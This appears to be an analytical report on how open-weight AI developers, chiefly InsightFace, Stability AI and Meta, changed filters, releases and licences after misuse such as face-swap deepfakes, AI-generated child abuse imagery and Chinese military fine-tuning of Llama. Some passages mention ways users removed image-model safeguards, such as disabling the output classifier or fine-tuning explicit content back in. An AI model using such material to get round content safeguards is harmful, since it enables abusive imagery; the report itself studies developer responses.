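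He did not describe the video, and the person who posted it was a collaborator, not a stranger who had downloaded the program. In a shorter version of the notice, he cites only a lack of interest and time. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has that version for the official repository, and it is unclear which he wrote first. In the longer notice, he still links his decision to stop to an abuse connected with the tool, though he mixes the ethical reason with personal betrayal and fatigue.

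Roop relied on inswapper_128, a face-swapping model from InsightFace, which develops software for analysing faces. Roop's author could not restrict that model by closing the program, because he had not made it. In *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping* (2025), InsightFace describes how others built on Roop. ReActor began as a copy that was easier to install, and FaceFusion offered more features. Roop itself still works, as its author pointed out when he closed it.

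InsightFace changed what it publishes. It left inswapper_128 unmaintained and directed users who wanted higher resolution to Picsi.Ai, its face-swapping product. On its website, InsightFace advertises two proprietary models that it says are more accurate, available through a paid API. In its 2025 article, it warns about misinformation, identity fraud and fake images of people made without their consent, and credits researchers and lawmakers with responding to these problems. It does not say that any of this influenced its releases.

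InsightFace withheld a more capable model, but the evidence suggests it did so for sales, and neither that decision nor an effort to remove a copy of inswapper_128 has a visible link to misuse. Hugging Face's notice, *Access to this model has been disabled*, cites a request from the model's author and the lack of a licence to redistribute it. InsightFace thus had a legal ground for removing copies, which Microsoft had given up by using the MIT licence. A developer who expects to regret a release might want to keep that legal ground, whatever InsightFace's motive was.

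### Why the clearest cases may be small

VibeVoice, YOLO and Roop are all narrow tools, and the people who ran them could make decisions without weighing a large business. Microsoft is a large company, but VibeVoice was a research project that it advised people not to use commercially without further testing, so withdrawing the code embarrassed the team without cutting off a product. Redmon and Roop's author answered to almost nobody. A company that has promised a model to cloud providers and paying customers would lose much more by making the same decision, and would have to persuade more people internally.

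Misuse of a voice or a face is also easier to notice. A person whose voice appears in a fake recording can deny having spoken the words, and VibeVoice's watermark could identify the model. A fraudulent email seldom comes with either clue, so the misuse is less likely to be traced to the model's developer.

Individuals may be more candid than companies. Redmon described his feelings in public, and Roop's developer admitted that he had not been supervising the project. Microsoft had far more staff to investigate but published less about the misuse than either of them did about their reasons. Large developers may therefore respond to abuse more often than the public record suggests. Three cases are too few to tell whether small teams act more readily or are just more open about their reasons.

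A developer's options after misuse probably depend most on how narrow the tool is. Microsoft could remove one component and keep a useful product, because a speech generator can read text aloud without being able to imitate a particular person. A general language model has no such component to remove, because it uses the same ability to write genuine and fraudulent invoices. Its developer has to change the training data, the refusal training or the licence instead.

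## Stability AI's filters and licences after abusive images

The developer of an image generator can do more in response to abuse than the developer of a language model. It can choose which pictures the model learns from, though it cannot remove the ability to draw people without ruining the product. In November 2022, three months after its first public release, Stability AI, the London company behind the Stable Diffusion image generators, filtered sexual images out of the training data for the next version. Its founder gave child abuse imagery as the reason. Two weeks later the company loosened the filter because users had complained about the results. Stability also rewrote its licence several times, though revenue and law explain those changes better than abuse does.

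| Date | Version | Sexual images in the training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 1.4 | No strict filter | OpenRAIL: commercial use allowed, harmful uses forbidden |
| October 2022 | 1.5, from Runway | No strict filter | OpenRAIL |
| November 2022 | 2.0 | Strict filter | OpenRAIL |
| December 2022 | 2.1 | Much looser filter in the last stage of training | OpenRAIL |
| July 2023 | SDXL 1.0 | Filtered | OpenRAIL |
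| November 2023 | SDXL Turbo | Filtered | Research and non-commercial use only |
| June 2024 | 3 Medium | Filtered | Free for non-commercial use, paid for commercial use |
| October 2024 | 3.5 | Filtered | Free below $1 million in annual revenue |

### Early abuse and a failed delay

Stable Diffusion generates pictures from written descriptions. Its makers trained it on part of LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion web images and their captions compiled by the German non-profit LAION. Stability published version 1.4 on 22 August 2022 and described two safeguards in its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allowed commercial use but forbade a list of harmful uses, and anyone who passed on the model had to pass on the licence too. The release also included a classifier that checked finished pictures and blocked undesirable ones. Stability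 said users could readily adjust it, and they could also turn it off.

Users of the forum 4chan were making nude images with leaked weights before the model's official release, according to the French AI news site ActuIA. On 22 September Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter to the White House, archived by Vote Smart, that people had used chat rooms to post generated photos of violently beaten Asian women. She wrote that 4chan had threads of generated pornography, some of it showing real people. She also quoted a message in which Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder and chief executive, told users who wanted to make offensive images to do it on their own hardware.

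Eshoo asked the government to consider export controls on such models. She thought it "plausible and probable" that people had already made pornographic images of real minors, but she did not cite a case. One reply to her letter, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the reaction a moral panic in its title.

Stability first responded by slowing its releases. In October 2022 Daniel Jeffries, then its chief information officer, wrote in a blog post that the company had held back Stable Diffusion 1.5 for longer than earlier updates. He said that regulators and the public wanted it to do more to stop people using the model illegally or to hurt others. But Stability did not control the release. Runway, a video software company that had developed the first models with Stability and a research group at LMU Munich, published version 1.5 itself that month.

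Stability asked Hugging Face to take the model down, then dropped the request, according to users in the Hugging Face discussion *Legal issue(s)*. One of them thanked Runway for holding Stability to its promise to release the model. Early reports of abuse may explain the delay, but this is an inference, because Jeffries cited public and official concern without naming an incident. The delay achieved very little because Runway also had the weights.

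### Filtering sexual images out of version 2.0

Stability released version 2.0 in late November 2022. In *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, it said that it had filtered the training images "to remove adult content" but gave no reason. Mostaque told users on Discord that Stability had to remove either children or sexual content, writing, "Can't have kids & nsfw [not safe for work] in an open model" (quoted in The Verge, 2022).

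Mostaque's argument rests on how image generators combine what they learn. A model that has seen astronauts and horses can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one. Similarly, a model that has learned what children and sexual acts look like may be able to combine them, even if its training data contained no abuse images. Stability could not sensibly remove children from a general image generator, so it removed the sexual images. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque said none of his critics could explain why it made sense to publish a model trained on both.

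The filter used a LAION detector that scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. Stability discarded every image that scored above 0.1. This low threshold removes many harmless images, such as those of people in swimming costumes, in order to catch most of the pornography.

Many users were furious. Artnet News quoted one who complained of "censorship" and asked what had happened to the model being a snapshot of the internet. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions, arguing that nobody limits what an artist can draw with a brush. Users also noticed that prompts for pictures in the style of Greg Rutkowski, a game artist who had objected to such copying, no longer worked as before.

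Mostaque said Stability had not removed any artists, but had replaced OpenAI's component for interpreting the user's words with one from LAION, trained on data that included fewer artists and celebrities. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* claimed instead that Stability had deleted famous modern artists' names from the image labels and was clearly trying to comply with copyright law. Artnet News reported that some people saw the changes as a way for Stability to protect itself before legal challenges arrived.

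Copyright might explain the changes affecting artists, but it does not explain the filter on sexual images. Stability may also have been worried about a different legal risk, since sexual images of children are a crime in most countries and it would not have wanted its name attached to them. But those images are illegal because of the harm they do, so this legal motive is hard to separate from concern about misuse. The filter also made the product worse at drawing people and angered its most committed users, so Stability had little commercial reason to choose such a strict setting. It might have hoped to reassure corporate customers, but they could already use its hosted service, where it controlled the output.

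The filter therefore came after public reports of abuse, addressed that kind of abuse, and had a drawback. But Mostaque cited a danger as his reason and mentioned no actual image, so the link is inferred, as it was for the encoder that Microsoft left out of its later speech model. The inference is still strong, because Stability must have chosen the data some weeks before the release, when Eshoo's letter and the 4chan threads were recent news.

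The filter has limits. Mostaque told unhappy users that they could add sexual images back through fine-tuning, since it is much easier to add content to a model than to take it out. Someone who wanted to make abusive images could do the same, or could use version 1.5, which was available. Stability also seems to have relaxed its older safeguard, the classifier for finished pictures, at the same time. Users in the fast.ai forum thread *Stable Diffusion v2* found that the classifier was off by default and could not find instructions for restoring it.

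### How far version 2.1 loosened the filter

Stability released version 2.1 on 7 December 2022, about two weeks after 2.0. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it explained that 2.0's filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the training data, making it harder to generate good pictures of them. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters," it wrote. It said the new filter still removed adult content but was less aggressive and produced fewer false positives.

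Stability trained version 2.1 briefly with the filter threshold at 0.1 and then for another 155,000 steps at 0.98, according to the training history on the model card, the document that accompanies a model's weights. The general description of the training data, which Microsoft reproduces in its Azure catalogue entry for 2.1, understates this change. It gives the threshold as 0.1 and calls it conservative.

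Version 2.1's filter would have admitted a beach photograph that scored 0.3 on the detector, which version 2.0's would have excluded. This was the improvement users wanted. But the new filter would also have admitted a picture that scored 0.9, meaning it was very likely to be unsafe, because Stability now discarded only images rated almost certainly unsafe.

Version 2.1 was probably still less able to produce explicit images than version 1.5, because most of its training had used the strict filter. Nobody outside Stability can say how much explicit material the looser setting let through, because that depends on how the scores were distributed. Mostaque had argued that an open model should not contain both children and sexual images. If the looser filter let in a meaningful number of explicit images, version 2.1 did not meet his standard, and Stability did not address this in the announcement.

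Stability kept the safeguard after the complaints, but in a weaker form. It told the NTIA in 2024 that it routinely filtered unsafe content out of its training data, and it repeated this in later commitments. But it had also learned that a strict filter could drive users away. Its submission, *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), counts 2,036 altered versions of SDXL, its main model of 2023, which 1,417 outside developers had published on Hugging Face. Many of these have nothing to do with sexual content, but they show how many people had the skills and interest to change what Stability released.

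### Who was responsible for the older models

As the older models gained a reputation for abuse, Stability changed how it described its role in them. In August 2022 it announced their release with "pleasure". In a statement for a congressional hearing in May 2023, Stability AI (2023) said it had "collaborated with research partners" to release Stable Diffusion. In March 2024 it told the NTIA that the Munich group had released version 1.0 and Runway version 1.5, and that Stability had taken over exclusive development only in late 2022.

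In May 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. Stability said it "did not approve the release" of the earlier model he had reportedly used, according to PBS. That is consistent with the history of version 1.5, which Runway published and Stability tried to have taken down. But the earlier announcement makes it hard for Stability to disown the first generation as a whole.

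The Wisconsin case is unusual because it combined a named person, a named model and a public accusation. It still led to no obvious change in Stability's next release. The company could reasonably reply that it had added its training-data filter eighteen months earlier, though on its *Stable Safety* page it promises filtered data only for versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI". An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the case would have changed anything if the filter had not existed.

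Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, apparently without a public explanation. Eight months earlier, a Stanford researcher had recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards, so the deletion could have been a response to reported misuse. But Runway also removed its other models from the site, and it had been selling its newer video models only as a hosted service for more than a year. It may just have been clearing out projects it no longer supported.

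Any link between the removal and misuse is therefore inferred, and weak. Other people soon put copies of version 1.5 back on Hugging Face. The removal did not change Runway's next release either, because the company had already stopped publishing the weights of its main products. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, Runway now says it screens its training data to exclude sexual content involving minors or adults.

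### The evidence from 2023

When Stability built its first filter, public claims about AI-generated child abuse imagery were mostly conjecture. Much firmer evidence came in late 2023. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, searched one dark-web forum for a month and found 20,254 AI-generated images. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 of them broke UK law.

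These figures show that people were making many such images, but the figures cannot be extrapolated to the whole internet because the IWF chose a forum where it expected to find them. They also do not show which version of which model produced each image. Common Sense Media, an American charity that reviews technology for families, says in its assessment, *Stable Diffusion*, that people have used the model to create child sexual abuse material.

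In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the training data, LAION-5B, for known abuse images. He took links that LAION's own detector had rated almost certainly unsafe and compared the images behind them with databases of such material, so that nobody had to look at them. He identified 3,226 suspected abuse entries, and outside experts, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, verified about a third. Cybernetic Forests' *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI* gives the verified figure as more than 1,000 links.

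The verified links make up fewer than one in five million of the dataset. The real number is higher, because Thiel's method could only find images that somebody had already catalogued. He thought the images had probably influenced the models, but he did not claim that they mattered much more than a model's general ability to combine sexual content with pictures of children, which was the reason Mostaque gave for the filter.

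Thiel's finding is worse for the 1.x models than for version 2. Stability's strict filter would have discarded images with scores as high as those he searched, and the looser one should have too. Images that nobody has found are a greater worry. Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, says general filters for adult content can miss abuse images, partly because offenders often produce them crudely to hide their origin. Such an image could have had a low score and passed through either filter.

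In April 2024 Stability joined other AI companies in commitments organised by Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. In *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, it promised to remove abuse images from its training data, keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content, test its models during development, and use the results in further training. In July it became a partner of the IWF.

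In its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI said that it had checked part of its training data against the IWF's and Thorn's lists of known abuse images and found no matches. It also said that it worked with a British police unit that investigates online child abuse before releasing Stable Diffusion 3, and that the testers could not produce any abuse images with the model.

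The link between Thiel's study and the lists is inferred from the fact that the lists came later and directly address the problem he found. The lists are weaker evidence about Stability than the 2022 filter, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made similar commitments to Thorn. The companies were responding to the general rise in AI-generated abuse images and to political pressure, and Stability may have joined mainly because its competitors did.

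Outsiders also have to rely on Stability's own account for most of this. Thorn's annual report in *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) links to Stability's own document instead of assessing the company's progress, and Thorn did not audit any of the companies. Stability checked only "a subset" of its current training data against the lists and did not give the subset's size. The police test is more reassuring, but it used the model as Stability built it, before any fine-tuning by outsiders.

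Stability said it had sent 13 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material over the year, and that no user had reported this kind of abuse of its models. The 13 reports came from its hosted services, and people running the models at home are unlikely to report themselves. The Wisconsin prosecution became public during the same year, so the absence of user reports is a poor measure of how much abuse there was. Stability had also committed to using public information to find out how people were abusing its models, but its summary of the first year includes no findings from this work.

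### Licences that followed the money

Stability originally planned to give models away and charge companies for a hosted service, which Mostaque called "a really good, tried and tested business model" in an interview with Sifted. The first year's licences fit that plan. OpenRAIL let anyone sell products based on the model, and Stability used versions of it for Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. It prohibited exploiting minors from the start, so reports of child abuse did not require a new clause.

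Stability ended its free terms in November 2023, when it released SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, for research and other non-commercial uses only. In December it introduced paid memberships. Individuals and researchers could still use the newer models for free, small businesses paid $20 a month, and larger ones had to negotiate a price. Abuse cannot explain this change, because someone making illegal images at home, and not as a business, would still have paid nothing.

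Financial pressure explains this well. Fortune (2024) reported that Mostaque resigned in March 2024 after quarrels with investors and the departure of many senior staff. The company's models were very popular, but it earned little from the people who downloaded them.

Stability released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024 on similar terms. The model had trouble drawing people lying on grass, and many users blamed the filtering of its training data, as they had with version 2.0. The terms for commercial users were also so confusing that Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, temporarily banned models based on it. Stability admitted that the release had fallen short on both quality and licensing, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3*. In July it replaced the licence with one that let individuals and businesses with annual revenue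 under $1 million use its models for free. It released version 3.5 on those terms in October.

Stability twice changed course within weeks of complaints from its users, once on the filter and once on the licence, but it had taken three months to respond to the first reports of abuse. This is partly because changing a licence or a filter threshold takes less time than training a model from scratch. Users could also put pressure on Stability, because they could keep using version 1.5 or switch to a competitor.

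### The 2025 ban on sexual content

Stability's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 July 2025, is the licence change that looks most like a response to abuse. It prohibits using the company's technology for any content relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts or sexual violence. The policy also lists child abuse and intimate images made without consent, but the new part is the ban on lawful pornography involving consenting or imaginary adults. The ban also applies to people who run the weights on their own machines.

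Stability's policy does not explain the ban. The company changed its *Terms of Service* (2025) on the same day, which suggests a general legal revision. The policy also forbids scoring people by their social behaviour, predicting crimes from personality traits, inferring employees' emotions and several other practices. The close match between this list and the prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act also suggests a legal revision. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began two days after Stability made the changes.

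The Act did not prohibit pornography, however, so the clause must have another explanation. By then Stability was selling mainly to large companies, which tend to dislike any association with pornography, and Britain had begun enforcing age checks for online pornography less than a week before. The ban also fits the long series of reports about abusive images, and a rule against all sexual content is simpler to enforce than one that depends on whether the person shown consented. This supports only a weak inference that the reports contributed to the ban, because Stability had received them for nearly three years and had other reasons to act in July 2025.

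The ban did affect companies that wanted to obey it. In *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), Civitai announced that it was dropping Stability's core models from its online image generator as of 30 July, and it also removed some images. It said it had worked up to the deadline to keep as much content as possible. These changes probably made explicit images slightly harder to produce for people who relied on such websites.

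The policy did much less about people who generate images on their own computers. It is also doubtful that it covers the older models. Stability claims that the policy applies to all its technology, but the licences named in it are the company's research, community and enterprise licences. Stable Diffusion 2.0, 2.1 and SDXL were released under OpenRAIL, which has narrower terms for sexual content, and people who accepted those terms could reasonably argue that they still apply.

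### Former Stability researchers and FLUX

Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion left Stability and founded Black Forest Labs, which released the FLUX.1 image generators in August 2024. One of them, Robin Rombach, had helped lead work on the original model and then headed Stability's team for the next generation. Black Forest Labs published the weights of two smaller versions and offered the most capable one only through an API. The wish to have a product to sell is enough to explain that decision, with or without any concern about abuse.

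The company was more explicit about safeguards in June 2025, when it published the weights of FLUX.1 Kontext, a model that edits existing pictures. It said in the model card that it had filtered sexual material out of the main training data and worked with the IWF to remove known abuse images from the data for later training. It said it had then trained the model further to resist abuse and tested it before release.

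Black Forest Labs presented these measures as a way to reduce risks it had identified before release. It mentioned child abuse images and intimate images made without consent, but did not say that anyone had made them with FLUX.1 or that its founders had learned from the abuse of Stable Diffusion. There is therefore no visible link between the measures and observed misuse. However, the founders almost certainly remembered the argument over version 2.0, and they adopted the same basic remedy that Stability had tried and then weakened.

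## Llama's licence after the leak and the reports of Chinese military use

Meta has repeatedly revised the licences for its Llama language models, and twice it loosened them soon after embarrassing news. In 2023 someone leaked the first LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to researchers, and four months later Meta released Llama 2 for businesses as well. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on a Llama model, and three days later Meta opened Llama to the US military. Meta does not appear to have publicly attributed either change to the news that preceded it.

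### The leak of the first LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in sizes up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could request it through Meta's GitHub page, but copies soon turned up on 4chan and the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*. Sen. Josh Hawley's office said in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) that the full model was online within days and Meta's vetting seemed minimal.

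On 6 June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warning that people could use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, 2023). They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing the model and how it was updating its policies now that anyone could get it. Most of the misuse they described was predicted, but they also wrote that people had already "dangerously abused" generative AI tools and cited the use of LLaMA to create Tinder profiles, according to HeySoCal's *Senators voice concerns over Meta’s AI language model LLaMA*.

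VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach". Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, six weeks after the letter. Businesses could now use the model for free, but those whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence. Meta's *LLAMA 2 Community License* (2023) also made an acceptable use policy part of the agreement and barred licensees from using the model or its output to improve other language models.

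Meta made LLaMA's successor easier to get, despite the senators' complaint that access to the original was too loose. The leak may still have influenced that decision. It had shown Meta that a request form could not stop a model from spreading, which gave the company reason to release the next weights openly and gain goodwill from doing so. But Meta would then have been responding to the failure of restricted access, not to misuse such as the Tinder profiles. Meta also had a commercial reason to build a following among developers while OpenAI sold access to closed models. The broader licence therefore has no visible link to misuse.

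The acceptable use policy matches the senators' letter more closely. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, written for the next generation of models, forbids all five abuses that the senators named. But almost any company's list of forbidden uses would include fraud, malware and harassment, and Stability had attached such a list to Stable Diffusion six months before LLaMA existed. The dates and wording support at most a weak inferred link between the letter and the policy.

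### ChatBIT, a military chatbot

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use. Some worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, and others at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. The paper received little international attention until Reuters described it on 1 November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024).

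The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended it to gather and process intelligence and provide reliable information for operational decisions. They reported that it beat some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's ChatGPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether ChatBIT had been put into service. They planned to explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

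Reports of Chinese military use disagree about which generation of Llama was involved. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. The Japan Times (2024), which carried the same Reuters story, has "an earlier Llama 2 13B". The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* and Mobile World Live, both summarising Reuters, leave out the 2. Both generations included a 13-billion-parameter version, so the size does not identify the generation. Reuters may have corrected the name and left the old date, or it may have given the right date but the wrong name.

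Which rule the researchers broke depends on which model they used. If they used Llama 2, they broke its acceptable use policy, which bans military applications. If they used the first LLaMA, Meta's separate research terms applied, though anyone with a leaked copy might never have agreed to any terms. In that case, ChatBIT would be a consequence of the 2023 leak, and no wording in a later licence could have prevented it.

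Besides the ChatBIT paper, Pomfret and Pang found one by two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which the United States says has ties to the Chinese army. They had used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming in airborne electronic warfare. A third paper described using Llama to process large amounts of data for the police. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, called the findings the first substantial evidence that Chinese military experts were systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's.

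All of this comes from the researchers' own publications, which show that they built or tried these systems. That is enough to breach the licence, but there is no evidence that a Chinese commander ever relied on one.

### What Meta said and did in November 2024

Before the story appeared, Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that "any use of our models by the People's Liberation Army is unauthorized" and contrary to the company's acceptable use policy. Meta also said that it took measures to prevent misuse, but it announced no new ones.

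Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned how much ChatBIT had achieved. She called its 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens, or fragments of words, that most models learn from. The comparison is misleading because the Chinese researchers were fine-tuning Llama, which had already learned from a huge body of text. Fine-tuning needs far less data, and that is the main attraction of starting from somebody else's weights. Her doubt about the results was still reasonable, because the paper did not define performance.

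In a further reply, reported by GZERO Media, Meta called the role of a "single, and outdated" version of an American model irrelevant. The 13-billion-parameter model, from 2023, was old by then, and William Hannas of Georgetown University told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar". But the Chinese researchers could download Llama 3.2, released that September, just as easily, so Meta's reply did not address what they might build next.

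On Monday 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US government agencies and the private companies supporting them could use Llama for defence and national security. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 companies that would bring the models to government, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Microsoft. He did not mention ChatBIT, the Reuters report or any use of Llama by the Chinese army. He described China as a rival investing heavily in its own open models, and argued that American ones should become the world's standard instead.

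### Reaction or existing plan

The post is good evidence that Meta had been preparing the policy for some time. Oracle was already building on Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI, a company that prepares data and models for government customers, was fine-tuning it for missions such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities, and Lockheed Martin had incorporated it into its software for developing AI. Arranging this with 14 companies would take longer than a weekend. The ban on military use also clearly covers fine-tuning a model to plan military operations, so Meta must either have given Scale AI permission before the announcement or let the company break the rules.

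Meta had more than a weekend to respond, because Reuters had interviewed Montgomery and Pineau before publishing. How much more is unknown. The paper had been public since June, so Meta could have planned an answer if it had read the paper that summer, but there is no sign that it did.

The date of the announcement is harder to explain as a coincidence. If Meta had been equally likely to announce the policy on any of the roughly 65 working days in the last three months of 2024, the chance of choosing the first one after the Reuters report would have been about 1 in 65. This overstates the case for a connection, because the two events may have had a common cause. The US government was finalising limits on American investment in Chinese AI that same week, and the subject was in the news. But a company expecting a report that its model had helped China's military had an obvious reason to bring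 forward an announcement that it was helping the United States.

Meta's permission for US defence work has no visible link to ChatBIT, because the work was already under way and American customers were reason enough to allow it. Its choice of 4 November as the date has an inferred link of moderate strength. Neither decision addressed the misuse itself, since allowing the Pentagon to use Llama does not make it harder for the Chinese army to do so. Meta was also changing who could use models it had already published, not how it would publish the next one.

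Meta soon extended the exception to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, explained this as support for the United States and its democratic allies, and said Meta would consult the US government before adding more countries. He did not mention Chinese use of Llama either.

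In practice, Meta's ban on military use now depended on who the user was. The French defence ministry could do things with Llama that the written policy forbade for everyone. In August 2026 the Llama 3 policy on Meta's website still banned military use and mentioned no exception. Meta handles exceptions separately, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. A government agency or partner that wants to use Llama for something the terms forbid can write to Meta, which considers such requests case by case.

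### How the terms changed from Llama 2 to Muse

| Model | Released | Main commercial limit | Military use | Training other models on its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | Banned | Banned |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Same | Banned | Banned |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Same | Banned | Allowed, with "Llama" in the new model's name |
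| Llama 3.2 and 3.3 | September and December 2024 | Same, plus limits in the EU | Banned | Same as 3.1 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Same, plus limits in the EU | Apparently banned | Same as 3.1 |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | None in the Apache 2.0 licence | No ban in the Apache 2.0 licence | No limit in the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Separate agreement for larger firms selling access | Not reported | Allowed |

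The Llama 3 policy has four parts. Users may not break the law or violate other people's rights, including through terrorism, child exploitation, harassment or malicious code. They may not use the model for activities that risk death or injury, or to deceive people, for example through fraud, disinformation, spam or fake reviews. They must also tell their own users about any known dangers of their system.

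The section of Llama's terms on death and injury bans military uses, warfare, espionage, nuclear industries and anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US State Department's rules on exporting weapons and defence technology. It also forbids using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company, which could not use the model to manage the grid of Burlington, a small American city, whatever certificates it held. The terms are therefore very broad, and a Chinese intelligence chatbot plainly violates them.

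Meta released Llama 3.3 a month after the Reuters report, and Llama 4 the following April. It seems to have kept its ban on military use for Llama 4. An index of software licences lists the US State Department among the names in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), and the Llama 3 policy mentions the department only in that ban. Meta does not appear to have added anything aimed at the Chinese army.

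Meta had little to gain from a new clause, since the old one already covered the case, but it could have written a more specific rule. From Llama 3.2 onwards, Meta's policies withhold rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the European Union. Meta could have excluded the Chinese army, or institutions on a US government blacklist, in the same way. The Llama 2 licence and the *Llama 3.2 Community License* require users to obey trade laws, but both came before the Reuters report.

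The licence clauses that changed have little to do with abuse. In July 2024, Meta began to allow developers to train other models on Llama's output if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name, which gave Meta free advertising. The limits on use in the EU look like a way to avoid European legal obligations, because they apply even to a Belgian student who wants to label holiday photographs. A company based outside the EU can still sell products containing the same models to customers there.

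### The Muse models

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and sell the material and forbids no particular uses. The hosting company Baseten describes the model as subject to "its terms and usage policy", which might mean that Meta attached separate conditions. If it did not, an army researcher in Beijing or an American defence contractor who had not asked permission could now fine-tune a Meta model for intelligence work without breaking its licence.

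Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time (CNA, *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*). Meta had first kept Muse Spark closed, partly because it found biological risks during development (Observer, *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'*, 2026). It gave the open version extra safety training (Mint, *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance*, 2026).

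The new model comes under Meta's own licence. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months, including revenue from affiliated companies, must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model through an API. Developers can still use the model to train smaller ones.

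The old limit of 700 million monthly users affected only a few very large companies, but the new one affects much smaller companies too. A hosting company with 50,000 customers and $30 million in revenue could sell access to Llama 4 without negotiating with Meta, but would have to negotiate to sell access to Muse Spark Open.

The clause closely resembles one that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had put in the licence for Kimi K3, which Willison (2026) quoted in July. Moonshot also set the threshold at $20 million over 12 months for companies that sell access to models. Its rule is stricter in that a company above the threshold needs an agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose, whereas Meta's requirement, as reported, applies to selling access. Both companies evidently want a share of what cloud providers earn from their models. A military institute that runs either model on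 its own computers and sells nothing would not trigger either clause.

News reports about Muse Spark Open focus on the revenue threshold and do not mention whether Meta kept a list of forbidden uses. Meta seems relaxed about Chinese users in general. Alexandr Wang, its head of AI, expects developers in China to use the model and regards foreign adoption as a good outcome, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. He may have meant commercial programmers, and nothing in the article suggests that he would welcome use by the Chinese military. Still, his comments do not treat Chinese access as a problem that the next release should solve.

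Competition explains Meta's move to Apache 2.0 better than ChatBIT does. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish strong models under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. A small American model with a long list of prohibitions would have been harder to recommend. The ban on military use had also become inconvenient for Meta once it was recruiting defence contractors as partners. Meta has not cited either reason for choosing Apache 2.0, and neither concerns protecting the public from misuse.

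### Enforcement

Pomfret and Pang noted that Meta had limited ways of enforcing its terms because the models were public. Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot see how people use downloaded copies of Llama, and its policy gives an email address for reporting violations.

GZERO Media refers to unspecified action by Meta against ChatBIT's developers, whereas in the Reuters report Meta spoke only of general measures to prevent misuse. No lawsuit, cancelled licence or demand to delete the model has become public. Any of these would probably have been futile, since an American court has little power over an institute of the Chinese army, and the researchers already had the weights. In July 2025 RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described enforcing the Llama 3 ban as a challenge.

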